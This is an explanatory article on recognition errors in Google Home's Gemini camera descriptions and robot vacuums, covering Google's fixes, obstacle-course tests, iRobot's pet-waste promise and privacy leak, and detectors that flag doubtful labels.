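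9to5Google also relays a more serious case from The Verge. A homeowner walked past a camera with a shotgun, and Gemini described the gun as a "garden tool". It also left a knife out of a summary. Gemini may have misrecognized the gun, since a long thin object carried around a house is usually a tool. Or Google may have told the model to avoid naming weapons. Google has not published its instructions, but it now lists gunshots among the sounds that a description can mention, so it evidently has no general rule against mentioning weapons.

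The 9to5Google reviewer noticed that descriptions became vague when the software seemed unsure of an object. Vagueness is a sensible way to handle doubt if the vaguer term is still true. "Person carrying a long object" would have been true of the shotgun, but "garden tool", though vaguer than "rake", is just as wrong.

Individual owners reported other errors on Reddit soon after the launch. In Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025), one user's Home Brief described somebody walking into the living room and sitting on a recliner, although the user said the house had been empty all day. Another user's indoor cameras reported a passing car's lights as a person moving in the room. Car lights may also explain the report from the empty house, but the article doesn't establish this. A third user's summary described a Toyota Corolla as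 a white Tesla Model 3. These are single-user reports that nobody has checked, and other users in the article said their summaries were accurate.

Professional reviewers disagreed too. SlashGear's *Can Gemini Make Google Home Less Awful?* tested questions about packages and dog walks and found the error rate "mercifully low". Gizmodo reports that its smart-home reviewer was unimpressed by Gemini's hallucinations, or made-up details. Both could be right if the software handles common events well and unusual ones badly, but neither outlet gives a count of errors.

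### Raccoons in Australia

In May 2026, an Australian Reddit user complained that Gemini kept describing cats as raccoons, even though the user had turned on personalisation and set the location to Australia. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* notes that Australia has no wild raccoons. The user's cameras also sometimes described kangaroos and wallabies as people. Another complaint was that Gemini called utes (Australian for pickup trucks) trucks, which is a difference in vocabulary and hardly an error.

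Android Authority suspects that Google trained the model on too few pictures from outside the United States. That would fit the earlier results on household objects from different countries. But Gemini did recognise some of the kangaroos, so it had learned what the animal looks like. The errors may come from dim or distant pictures, where the model has to rely more on which animals it has learned are likely.

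A location prior would change those expectations. It is an estimate, made before anyone looks at the picture, of how likely each animal is to turn up at that place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate with new evidence, combines it with the picture:

P(raccoon | picture) / P(cat | picture) = P(raccoon) / P(cat) × P(picture | raccoon) / P(picture | cat)

The last fraction measures how much better the picture fits a raccoon than a cat. Suppose every visitor is either a raccoon or a cat, and a blurry night picture fits a raccoon four times as well as it fits a cat. The shares of visits below are made up.

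| Place | Visits by raccoons | Visits by cats | Chance that this one is a raccoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US garden near woods | 30% | 70% | 63% |
| US garden in a city | 5% | 95% | 17% |
| Australian garden | 1 in a million | Nearly all | 0.0004% |

In the first row, the odds of a raccoon are 0.3 / 0.7 × 4 = 1.71 to 1, or a probability of 63%, so "raccoon" is the better answer. In Australia, the same picture almost certainly shows a cat. It would have to fit a raccoon about a million times as well as a cat for the two answers to be equally likely.

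The maker of a classifier can add such a prior after training. For each label, the maker multiplies the score by the animal's local frequency divided by its frequency in the training pictures, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a vision-language model, the obvious method is to mention the location in the prompt, but the model may not shift its answer by the right amount. It is unclear whether Google tells the model where a camera is. In March 2026, Google announced that its voice assistant would use the home address for weather and news, but the announcement didn't mention camera descriptions.

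A location prior would help less with the kangaroos, because Australia has plenty of both kangaroos and people. If kangaroos visit a rural garden at night ten times as often as people do, and a picture fits a person three times as well as a kangaroo, the odds of a person are 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. "Kangaroo" is the most likely answer, but a camera that gave it every time would miss a person in almost a quarter of such clips, so the owner might well prefer the false alarms.

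### Google's changes since the launch

Google has announced a series of remedies, most of them in its release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Feedback card under each description, with choices such as "Missed familiar face" |
| 24 November 2025 | No new descriptions for clips in which the software detects only motion |
| 22 December 2025 | Better at telling cats from dogs at a distance, and at animals' colours in poor light |
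| 12 January 2026 | Feedback button on the page for each event, for a quick thumbs up or down |
| 11 May 2026 | Spoken questions about recordings can draw on facts that the owner saved in Ask Home |
| 2 June 2026 | Pet Memory, which stores details about the household's pets |
| 23 June 2026 | Face library that updates itself, and clothing as a clue when no face is visible |
| 17 November 2026 | More precise Activity Zones on the newest wired cameras |

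The December entry is in effect an admission that the software had been confusing cats and dogs. McNeal (2026), in *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*, reports the June changes to face recognition. Using clothing as a cue should help when a family member has their back to the camera, but it could also lead the software to give that person's name to a visitor in a similar coat. Activity Zones are parts of the view that the owner marks for alerts. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reports that Google made their boundaries more precise to cut false alerts from movement just outside a zone. This might have prevented a false alert for another of the Reddit users, whose camera described a dog on a walk across the street as a person on the porch.

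Tapping the thumbs-down button opens a few questions and a text box, and Google says this feedback helps improve its descriptions in general. The company doesn't mention changing the description the owner rejected, so the mention of a raccoon may well stay in the history. Since May 2026, owners have also been able to donate the clip itself, which Google may use to train its models.

Facts saved in Ask Home work differently. If an owner saves Google's example, "our nanny's name is Alice", they can then ask when the nanny came home, and the software searches for the face tagged as Alice. The software uses the saved fact to interpret the question, but the fact doesn't make the camera any better at recognising Alice.

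Nobody seems to have published data on whether these changes reduced errors. Google's release notes contain figures for speed, such as a gain of up to 1.5 seconds when switching on lights, but none for recognition. Google also says it writes the notes with Gemini's help and that they may need corrections. Owners' impressions can't show whether errors fell, because the weather, the visitors and the software all change from month to month. A fair test would run the same few hundred clips through the old and new versions and count the wrong nouns in each version's descriptions.

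### Pet Memory and the stray cat

Pet Memory lets an owner tell Ask Home a pet's name and type, so a description can read "Fido is walking in the kitchen" instead of "A dog is walking in the kitchen". The feature works with indoor cameras, so it would not have helped if the Australian cats were out in the yard. Google says it offers the feature because remembering such details reduces misidentifications.

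That may be true even if the feature hides the animals an owner most wants to know about. Imagine an indoor camera that records 1,000 clips of an animal. Fido appears in 990 of them, and a stray cat that came in through the dog flap appears in the other 10. Without Pet Memory, the software confuses the two animals in 5% of clips. It makes about 50 mistakes, nearly all of them about Fido, and correctly reports the stray in nine or ten of its 10 clips.

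Now suppose the software calls every animal Fido because the household has a dog. Mistakes drop from 50 to 10, but the software never reports the cat.

With these numbers, this rule gives the most correct answers. About 59 clips look like a cat to the software, and about 50 of them show Fido, so "Fido" is the best guess for each one. If the software confused the animals in only 0.5% of clips, about five of the Fido clips would look like a cat, along with nearly all ten clips of the stray, and "cat" would become the better guess. A household fact is therefore most likely to hide a stranger when the picture is poor. One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the description, for instance "an animal, probably Fido".

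A stray dog is even harder to identify. Android Authority's *Google Home unleashes new personalized pet updates* (2026) introduces the feature with the example of a dog in the kitchen that could be yours or one that wandered in. A name and a type aren't enough to tell them apart, because both are dogs. The software would need to know what Fido looks like. Households with two cats have the same problem every day.

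The Verge tried Pet Memory in August 2026, hoping to reduce a constant stream of alerts. *Google's Pet Memory forgot who my cats are* (2026), AInauten News' summary of the trial, reports that the feature failed to remember the tester's cats. The trial covered only one household, but it is the only independent test of the feature to have surfaced. According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, owners who suspect that a saved fact is causing errors can ask "What do you remember?" and tell the app to forget everything.

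### How sure is a sentence?

None of Google's sample descriptions contains a percentage or a word such as "possibly". The 9to5Google reviewer complained of "absurd overconfidence", but as with the refrigerator, the phrase describes only the wording. Google could ask Gemini to rate how sure it is of each description, then withhold or soften the doubtful ones. This would work only if the ratings were lower when the descriptions were less accurate.

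In the 2026 food experiment by Ferdous described earlier, a small model's stated confidence averaged just below 0.9, even in darkness that reduced it to guessing. If a night camera behaved like that, a confidence threshold of 0.8 would let through nearly all its descriptions, and a threshold of 0.95 would probably block most of the correct ones along with the wrong ones. *VL-Calibration*, also from 2026, found that special training can bring stated confidence much closer to accuracy, so overconfidence isn't inherent in this kind of model. But its tests involved reasoning problems, and Ferdous used small models and still photographs, so neither result applies directly to Gemini's descriptions of a dark garden, for which Google has published no figures.

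A sentence can also be wrong in more ways than a single label can. "Ben loads a bicycle into the car" contains at least four claims, about the person, the action, the object and the place. If each is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sentence is right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If the bicycle was the doubtful part, the owner couldn't tell that from a single score of 0.81.

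The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words are more specific, but they can mislead because the model computes each one as if the words before it were correct. Suppose it gives "raccoon" a probability of 0.55 and "cat" 0.45, and outputs "raccoon". It might then add "knocks", "over" and "bin" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, because raccoons are known for knocking over bins. The average for the four words is 0.84, which looks fairly safe. Only the 0.55 for "raccoon" shows that the choice of animal was close to a coin toss.

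### When a description switches something on

On 27 May 2026, Google began letting owners use camera events to trigger other devices. The owner types a description of an event, then chooses which cameras should look for it and what should happen next. Google's examples include "Raccoon near trash bin", and Android Authority's *Google Home is supercharging what your smart cameras can do* (2026) suggests floodlights that come on when a raccoon approaches the bins. Owners could already build automations around simple detections such as "animal seen", but the new triggers use far more specific descriptions, which are easier to get wrong.

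An owner can catch a wrong noun in an alert by glancing at the clip, but when the description triggers an automation, devices act before anyone has looked. Google's *Supported automation starters, conditions & actions* lists actions such as locking a door, arming a security system and opening or closing the gate of a chicken coop. If a household set the gate to close when a raccoon appeared and the software mistook the raccoon for a cat, the gate would stay open, and the owner might not learn of the mistake until the chickens had been attacked.

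Some of the errors from 2025 would have set off the wrong automation. Google's suggested triggers also include "Package on porch" and "Person takes out the trash", two events the software had confused at the 9to5Google reviewer's house about six months earlier.

When an event is rare, most alerts for it can be false even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose raccoons visit twice a month and the camera always recognises them. It also records 600 other clips a month and wrongly reports a raccoon in 1% of them. The floodlights then come on twice for raccoons and six times for something else, so three out of four activations are false. In the Australian garden, where there are no raccoons, every activation would be false.

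Google doesn't explain whether the software compares the trigger with the description it has already written or checks the video again. If it checks the video again, the lights could come on for a raccoon while the history records a cat, and the owner would struggle to work out why.

In its instructions for the feature, Google warns that a trigger may take a minute or so and tells owners not to rely on it for anything urgent or "for any safety and security purposes". It also advises them to describe only things the camera can see clearly. This is good advice, and floodlights are a reasonable use because a false activation does little harm. But the features run on security cameras, and Google lets an automation arm a security system.

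Google announced on 4 November that it was bringing these descriptions, along with Home Brief and searchable video, to AT&T Connected Life, which includes professional monitoring (Chen, 2026, *Gemini for Home Joins AT&T Smart Security Platform*). If the monitoring staff read the descriptions, a phrase like "garden tool" could influence whether they call the police.

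## Robot vacuums that must avoid what they cannot name

Robot vacuums depend less on correct labels than a camera that turns on floodlights for a raccoon, which must identify the animal correctly. A robot can steer around an object in its path without determining whether it is a sock, a toy or a mess left by the dog. A wrong label does no harm as long as the robot keeps its distance.

The dog's mess is the worst of these to misidentify, because a robot that drives through it can spread it across the floor with its wheels and brushes.

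### Detecting an object and recognising it

A robot detects an object when it registers that something is there, and recognises it when it identifies what that thing is. Most of its sensors help only with detection. The simplest is a movable bumper that triggers a switch on contact. In *Obstacle Avoidance*, a guide to the tests run by the review company RTINGS, Lanctot questions whether this counts as avoidance, since the robot has already hit the object.

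Lidar measures distance by timing the return of an infrared laser pulse. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 10 nanoseconds has travelled 3 metres, to an object 1.5 metres away and back. Robots mainly use lidar to map rooms. The sensor often sits on top of the robot, several inches above the floor, so it can miss a sock or a cable, as Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* points out. Jakab explains in *Household Adaptability* that lidar can also register a mirror as an opening into another room, and some robots then drive into the mirror.

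A robot with structured light projects an infrared pattern onto the floor just ahead and measures how objects distort it. A shoe distorts the pattern a lot, even in the dark, but a flat sock hardly changes it. Vacuum Wars found that robots relying on structured light alone were among the weaker performers.

A colour camera records the colours and textures that software needs to recognise objects, but it needs light. iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuums, says on its support page *Camera, PrecisionVision™, and Obstacle Image Review* that the lamp on its camera models is too weak for them to run in the dark. Expensive robots usually combine several sensors.

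Roborock has sold both kinds of system. According to Vacuum Wars' *How AI Works in Robot Vacuums*, Roborock's Reactive Tech robots react to every obstacle in the same programmed way, while its ReactiveAI robots try to identify the object and adjust their reaction to a sock, a shoe or a pet.

Recognizing objects mostly helps a robot vacuum leave less floor uncleaned. A robot that keeps 20 cm away from a round object 10 cm across leaves a ring of about 1,900 square centimetres uncleaned. With a 5 cm margin, the ring shrinks to about 240 square centimetres. A robot that can't tell a shoe from pet waste has to use the wide margin for both, or risk using the narrow one for both.

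Flat objects are an exception, because recognising them also affects safety. A thin cable on a thick carpet barely rises above the fibres, so depth sensors may miss it, and the robot may avoid it only if the camera software picks it out.

### Why the likeliest label can be a bad guide

Suppose that driving over pet waste is 100 times as bad for an owner as leaving a patch of floor uncleaned. If these harms are scored as 100 and 1, and p is the probability that a dark mark ahead is waste, then driving on has an expected harm of 100 × p, while skipping the patch always has a harm of 1. The robot should therefore steer away whenever p is above 1%.

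Now suppose the software gives the mark these probabilities.

| What the mark might be | Probability | Cost of driving over it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet pattern | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Pet waste | 0.03 | 100 | 3 |

Driving on has an expected loss of 3, so the robot should skip the patch, even though "shadow" is 30 times as likely as "pet waste". A robot that acted only on the most likely label would drive on, because "shadow" has a confidence score of 0.90.

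The robot doesn't need to identify the hazard to avoid it. Suppose sucking up a cable carries a penalty of 20, which gives cables a threshold of 5%. If a mark has a 3.5% chance of being a cable and a 0.5% chance of being waste, both probabilities are below their thresholds. But the expected penalty for driving on is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is more than the penalty of 1 for steering away, so the robot should still steer away.

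A robot that follows this rule will usually be wrong when it swerves. If it meets 1,000 doubtful marks in a year, five of which are waste, and avoids 100 marks including all five, it skips 95 harmless patches and incurs a total penalty of 100. A robot that labelled every mark a shadow would be right 99.5% of the time but incur a penalty of 500.

The calculation depends on small probabilities, which classifiers may estimate badly. The calibration studies described earlier checked the score of the chosen label, but the robot's decision depends on whether an unlikely label has a probability of 0.5% or 2%. If a vacuum's classifier gave "shadow" a score as close to 1 as the typical scores Ullah and Khojasteh measured, almost no probability would be left for "pet waste", and the 1% rule would never take effect.

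An object outside the closed label set causes a similar problem, since its score for "pet waste" may be low only because another label fits slightly better. A sensible backup is to avoid anything that the depth sensors detect but the classifier can't name with enough certainty. Makers don't publish their rules in this detail, so it isn't clear which robots weigh consequences this way and which have a fixed reaction for each label.

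### Two obstacle courses

RTINGS tests how a robot vacuum behaves around objects, regardless of how it labels them. Its testers put shoes, a flat sock and imitation pet waste on both bare floor and carpet. They add a loosely coiled extension cord and a steel pet bowl to the bare floor, and a USB cable to the carpet. They put each object in the same place for every robot.

For each object, the testers record whether the robot avoided it and whether they had to step in, for example because the robot had sucked up a cable. Any contact with the waste counts as an intervention. Avoidance and intervention rates on bare floor make up 56% of the score, and those on carpet make up 40%. The remaining 4% is a bonus for always avoiding the waste.

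These weights are far from 100 to 1. If RTINGS converts the rates to points proportionally, a robot that touched the waste on the bare floor but did everything else perfectly would score about 8.5 out of 10. One that avoided the waste but nudged both pairs of shoes would score about 8.9. Pet owners should therefore check the waste result as well as the overall score.

The testers run the course three times. Jakab wrote in *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog* in April 2025 that they combine the results, but Lanctot wrote in June that they score the worst run. Scoring the worst run suits a rare but serious mistake better, since averaging would make the mistake count for less. Even so, three runs with two deposits each give a robot only six chances to fail. A robot that hit a deposit one time in 20 would avoid all six about 74% of the time.

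In 2025, RTINGS retested the Roomba j7+, which has a front camera, and scored it 8.4 for obstacle handling (*iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review*, 2021). The basic Roomba i1, which has no front camera, scored 5.4 (*iRobot Roomba i1 Robot Vacuum Review*, 2022). The camera probably accounts for some of the gap, but the robots differ in other ways, and the score also covers how they handle furniture.

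Vacuum Wars, a review site that buys its robots at retail but earns commission on sales, tests them on a course of 24 objects, including cords, fabric, toys and imitation waste. It also runs a "torture test" with many obstacles crowded into a room. In its ranking as of early November 2026, the Eufy Omni S2 had avoided all 24 objects, and the other four robots in the top five had each avoided 23.

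That difference is too small to show which robot is better. If a robot avoids each object 96% of the time, it will score 24 in about 38% of trials and 23 just as often. The results do show that good robots now avoid most household clutter. Vacuum Wars still advises owners to clean up after pets before a run, and lists charging cables, drawstrings, socks and very small toys among the hardest objects.

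### Floor left uncleaned

Dyson's Spot+Scrub Ai robot combines lidar with a colour camera. *Dyson Spot+Scrub Ai Robot Vacuum Review* (RTINGS, 2026) reports that it reliably avoided pet waste on both test surfaces but skips floor near obstacles. Although it recognises furniture well, it stays out of the space under chairs and coat racks where other robots would try to clean. Dreame's Aqua10 Ultra Roller got around household obstacles more smoothly and picked up more dirt, but it didn't always avoid pet waste.

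Which of the two robots suits a household better depends partly on how often its pets have accidents. Suppose the cautious robot runs daily and skips five more patches per run than the bolder one, or 150 a month. The pet has one accident a month, and the bolder robot hits one in five of them. If hitting the waste is again counted as 100 times as bad as skipping a patch, the monthly harm is equivalent to 150 skipped patches for the cautious robot and 20 for the bolder one. The cautious robot would be the better choice only if hitting the waste were more than 750 times as bad as skipping a patch. These numbers are invented, but they show that a robot can be too cautious even for an owner who dreads the mess. With an untrained puppy that has an accident every day, the bolder robot's total would rise to 600 a month, and the cautious one would be better.

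An oversensitive detector can also make a robot unpredictable. *iRobot Roomba j9+ Robot Vacuum Review* attributes the robot's erratic routes and sometimes unfinished rooms to "overly sensitive hazard detection", the dirt detection and the lack of lidar. Jakab reports that the much simpler Roomba i4 scored very well at working around furniture because it moves slowly and covers the room thoroughly. That test used large objects such as chairs and a TV stand, so it doesn't show that the i4 would avoid a cable.

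### What a count of 300 objects measures

Makers often advertise how many objects their robots can recognise. iRobot said its Combo j7+ could recognise more than 80 common objects. Vacuum Wars lists more than 300 for two robots, the MOVA V70 Ultra Complete and the Narwal Freo 20. Both avoided 23 of the 24 objects on the site's test course, as did two Ecovacs models for which the site lists no count.

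As with the refrigerator's 2,000 foods, such a count doesn't show how often the names are right, how often the robot notices a sock, or how it then behaves. A robot with 300 labels could still miss every fifth sock. iRobot's support page marks only two obstacles for the j6, cables and pet waste, but a robot with such a short list could be excellent at finding them.

Many of the extra labels also don't change the robot's route. If it treats slippers and trainers alike, telling them apart doesn't protect either. A long list may still help indirectly, because training on more categories helped networks distinguish known from unknown objects in the experiments described earlier. Narwal plans to go further with its Flow 2, which may send pictures of unfamiliar objects to a vision-language model in the cloud. Vacuum Wars suggests this could make the range of recognisable items almost limitless,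 and a count of them would then mean very little.

A more useful figure would be the share of encounters in which the robot touched the object, reported separately for cables, socks and waste, and for bright and dim rooms.

### iRobot's pet-waste promise

When iRobot (2021) launched the Roomba j7+ in September 2021, it said the robot was "guaranteed to detect and maneuver around" a puppy's mess. Under its Pet Owner Official Promise (P.O.O.P.), the company would replace any j7+ that failed to avoid solid pet waste in the first year.

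iRobot's terms are narrower than its slogan. In Australia and New Zealand, iRobot covers only solid waste from cats and dogs, not vomit or hairballs. It doesn't pay for carpet damage or cleaning, and owners must report the incident within seven days. The promise is void if they use the robot with the avoidance feature off. iRobot's *Pet Owner Official Promise* tells owners who receive a replacement to switch the feature on, since leaving it off makes a second incident more likely. On the j series and the Combo 10 Max, the feature doesn't work while the robot is mapping the home, so iRobot advises owners to clear the floor first.

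Coverage varies by country. The Australian terms list ten models, up to the Max 705 and 708, while iRobot's terms for Britain and eight other European countries cover only the j7 and j7+. The American page, iRobot's *What is P.O.O.P?*, lists only the j7+. In July 2026, iRobot (2026) announced five new robots and advertised that three of them avoid pet waste, but didn't mention the promise. The Canadian product page for the most advanced of them, iRobot's *Roomba® Max 775 Combo Robot + AutoWash™ Dock*, doesn't mention it either. Buyers of the new models may therefore not be covered.

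iRobot's replacement promise is some evidence that the company expected few failures, but it doesn't show how few. If 2% of buyers made a claim and each replacement cost the company $400, the average cost would be $8 per robot sold, which a company could easily afford on a robot priced at $849. iRobot has not published the number of claims. That number would be a rare measure of errors in real homes, though it would miss failures that owners never claimed for.

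### Photographs that ask what to do

iRobot also built a way for owners to correct the robot. If they opt in to Obstacle Image Review, the robot photographs the obstacles it avoided and sends the pictures to their phone. iRobot's *Image review help* lists four possible answers.

| Owner's answer | What the robot does | iRobot's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary obstacle here | Tries to clean the area next time | Charging cords, solid pet waste |
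| Add Keep Out Zone | Always avoids the area | Power strips, Wi-Fi routers |
| No Obstacle Here | Ignores its detections in the area | Shadows, carpet patterns, fixed cables |
| I'm not sure | Tries to clean the area again in future | Unclear pictures |

In each of these answers, the owner tells the robot how to treat a place without naming the object, which is all the robot needs to plan its route. A later section compares this with other ways of asking users.

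The feature is especially useful for mistakes that would otherwise recur. A robot that takes a dark pattern in a rug for a cable will skip the same patch on every run, and dirt will build up there. One tap on "No Obstacle Here" can prevent this. But if a dog later leaves a mess on that rug, a robot that ignores all its detections there might drive through it. iRobot doesn't explain whether the answer switches off every kind of detection in the area or only the kind that was wrong. Under the cost rule, a false alarm justifies lowering the estimated probability of an obstacle, but not to zero.

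In 2026, iRobot's support page still described the photo review in the iRobot Home app, along with a "Tidy Up" run, in which the robot returns to skipped areas after the owner has cleared them. The Max 775 uses the Roomba Home app instead, and its product page doesn't mention photo review.

### Pictures from testers' homes

A network needs pictures taken from a few inches above the floor to recognise a sock from that height. Photographs shared online rarely show a hallway from so low, so vacuum makers have good reason to collect their own. But a camera moving through a home also records the people who live there.

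In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that private pictures taken by Roombas had ended up on social media. Development versions of the j7 took them in 2020, according to passages quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*. iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, which hires people to label training data. Workers in Venezuela, whose job was to mark the objects in each room, shared at least 15 of the images in online groups. One series showed a woman on the toilet, and another picture showed a child's face.

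iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the images. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, argued that the company needed such data to train its object recognition, and stressed that the pictures came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Nearly a dozen testers then contacted the magazine. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the agreements they shared allowed iRobot to use their images for machine learning and object detection, but never stated that other people would look at personal pictures. Some testers had received a gift card worth as little as $30.

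Angle's argument explains why iRobot collected pictures of floors, but not why labellers had to see faces. Someone marking cables and socks doesn't need to know who is in the room. iRobot could have blurred people or removed the frames that showed them before sending images to labellers, though this would have taken extra work and lost some useful pictures. Depth sensors can also reduce the problem, since they let a robot avoid a shoe-sized object by its shape without first learning from thousands of photographs of shoes.

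iRobot now states that only people with access to a customer's account can view the customer's obstacle photographs, and that it deletes them after 30 days unless the owner contributes them to its image database. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* notes that iRobot's privacy policy also allows connected robots to send the company room names, floor maps and lists of detected objects. The article also describes a DJI Romo owner who gained access to about 7,000 other people's robots while trying to control their own vacuum remotely. DJI says it fixed the flaw in February 2026.

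## Software that tries to catch wrong labels

A robot vacuum can steer around an object without naming it, but a refrigerator has to name foods to list them. To mark the doubtful names, it needs software called a detector, and researchers have developed many of these. A detector calculates a number for each picture, and the product withholds the label if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

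A detector should catch the classifier's mistakes, such as a pepper labelled as a tomato when the classifier has labels for both. It should also flag objects for which the classifier has no correct label, such as a bandage. A detector can do one of these well and the other poorly.

### The top softmax score

The simplest detector is the confidence score. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well this score, the top softmax score, separates pictures that a product should accept from those it should reject. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen picture that should be accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should be rejected. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

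| Network trained on | Pictures to reject | AUROC | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Misread digits | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled pictures | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mislabelled pictures | 87% | 66% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 91% | 56% |

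The digit reader gave random noise an average score of 91%, but its AUROC was still 90% because most real digits scored even higher. A threshold can therefore be useful even when the scores are far too high, if the maker sets it by testing the product rather than by assuming that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

AUROC can also make a detector look better than it would seem in use, because it does not depend on how rare errors are. The CIFAR-10 network mislabelled only 5% of its test pictures, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured what share of the flagged pictures were really mistakes, averaged over different thresholds. The result was about 43%, far better than the 5% expected from flagging pictures at random, but more than half of the warnings were still typically false alarms.

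### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the standard correction for badly calibrated scores, divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before softmax. The table shows how it changes the scores for the carrot photograph with logits of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Temperature | Carrot | Tomato | Pepper | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
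| 2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Carrot has the highest probability in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Temperature scaling therefore never corrects a wrong label. To choose T, the maker takes labelled pictures that the network was not trained on and finds the value that makes their correct labels most probable overall.

This simple method works well on familiar pictures. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of an ImageNet network from 5.5% to 1.9%. They also tried a more flexible correction that mixes the logits using a full table of weights. With 100 labels, that table has about 10,000 entries, too many to fit reliably to a small set of pictures, and the CIFAR-100 network's calibration error rose to 25.5%.

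Calibrated scores help a maker choose a threshold. A product that should ask about any label with less than an 80% chance of being right can then use a threshold of 0.8. But temperature scaling keeps the pictures in nearly the same order of confidence, so a product that asks about its 10 least certain items will ask about mostly the same ones as before. It also can't separate the two carrot photographs, because both score 0.65 at a temperature of 2, even though the evidence in one is weak.

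### The energy score

Liu and colleagues proposed a score that keeps the information about the overall level of the logits. They call it the energy:

E = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K labels, and the sum in brackets is the denominator of the softmax formula. For the carrot photograph with strong evidence, the sum is 59.97 and the energy is −4.09. For the one with weak evidence, where every logit is 10 lower, the sum is 0.0027 and the energy is +5.91. Lower energy means stronger evidence for the labels as a whole. A threshold of 0 would accept the first photograph and reject the second, although softmax gives both a score of 0.91.

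The difference disappears in softmax because the logarithm of the top score equals the energy plus the highest logit. This sum is −4.09 + 4 = −0.09 for the first photograph and 5.91 − 6 = −0.09 for the second. In the earlier real example, an animal or vehicle scored 1.0 and a house number scored 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

A product has to use one threshold, so researchers often set it to accept 95% of known items and report what share of unknown items it also accepts. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score accepted 33% of unknown pictures, averaged over six collections, compared with 51% for the softmax score. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no maker would choose, and its average hardly changed, rising from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers, AUROC fell slightly, although the share accepted dropped from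 48% to 36%.

Energy has weaknesses too. Poor lighting alone might shift the overall level of the logits. Energy is also poor at catching ordinary confusion. The small red pepper from the first section scored only 0.55 as a tomato, but its energy is about −3.6, close to that of the clear carrot, because the picture provides strong evidence for two vegetables. Shin and Kim tested how well each score separates the right answers of the image network ViT-B/16 from its mistakes on altered and unusual pictures. Energy had an AUROC of 77%, compared with 85% for the softmax score.

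### Distance from known examples

Other detectors examine the features directly, before the last layer turns them into logits. One reason to do this is *COSTARR*'s attenuation hypothesis, described earlier, that the last layer may discard evidence that an object is unfamiliar.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a simple way to detect unknown objects. The software runs the training pictures through the network and stores each picture's features as a vector rescaled to length 1. It converts a new picture the same way, measures its distance to every stored vector, and finds the kth smallest distance, where k is a number the maker chooses. If that distance is above a threshold, the software treats the object as unknown. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold. With 1,000 stored pictures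 and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, the maker calculates the same distance for each stored picture, sorts the results from smallest to largest, and uses the 950th as the threshold.

The carrot and the orange cloth from the section on unknown things show what measuring distance adds. The carrot had features of 1.5 for orangeness, 1 for taper and 0 for woven texture, and the cloth had 1.5, 1 and 5. After rescaling, the cloth is 1.15 away from the carrot, while a slightly different carrot, with features of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.09 away. Most of the distance between the carrot and the cloth comes from the woven texture, which barely changed the carrot logit.

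However, distance measures how unusual a picture is, and an unusual picture can still have the right label. A carrot seen end-on may be far from all the stored carrots, in which case the software would flag a correct label. A parsnip mislabeled as a carrot may have features so close to a carrot's that the software misses the error. Rescaling also discards the overall size of the features, which is sometimes useful information.

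Rajasekaran and colleagues try to recover some of it with their detector, COMBOOD, which records the largest and smallest values at each stage of the network. It compares these with the averages for training pictures, allowing for how much each value normally varies, and adds the result to the nearest-neighbour score.

### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed adding outliers to the network's training. Outliers are real pictures that none of the labels fits. The method works like the training with noise and blended images described earlier, but uses a large and varied collection of these pictures instead. They hoped that a network trained to give outliers low scores would also give low scores to other unknown things.

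Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to energy by penalising the network during training when a known picture's energy rises above one limit or an outlier's falls below another. This opens a gap between the energies of the two groups. They took the outliers from a collection of 80 million small web pictures, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR.

| Detector for a CIFAR-10 network | Unknown pictures accepted, with 95% of known ones accepted |
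|---|---|
| Softmax score, ordinary training | 51.0% |
| Energy, ordinary training | 33.0% |
| Softmax score, trained on outliers | 8.5% |
| Energy, trained on outliers | 3.3% |

Training on outliers helped far more than changing the formula. But the unknown pictures in this test were textures, house numbers and scenes, which look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal outcome of energy training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the known pictures from the chosen outliers, so an object that resembles neither group could end up on either side.

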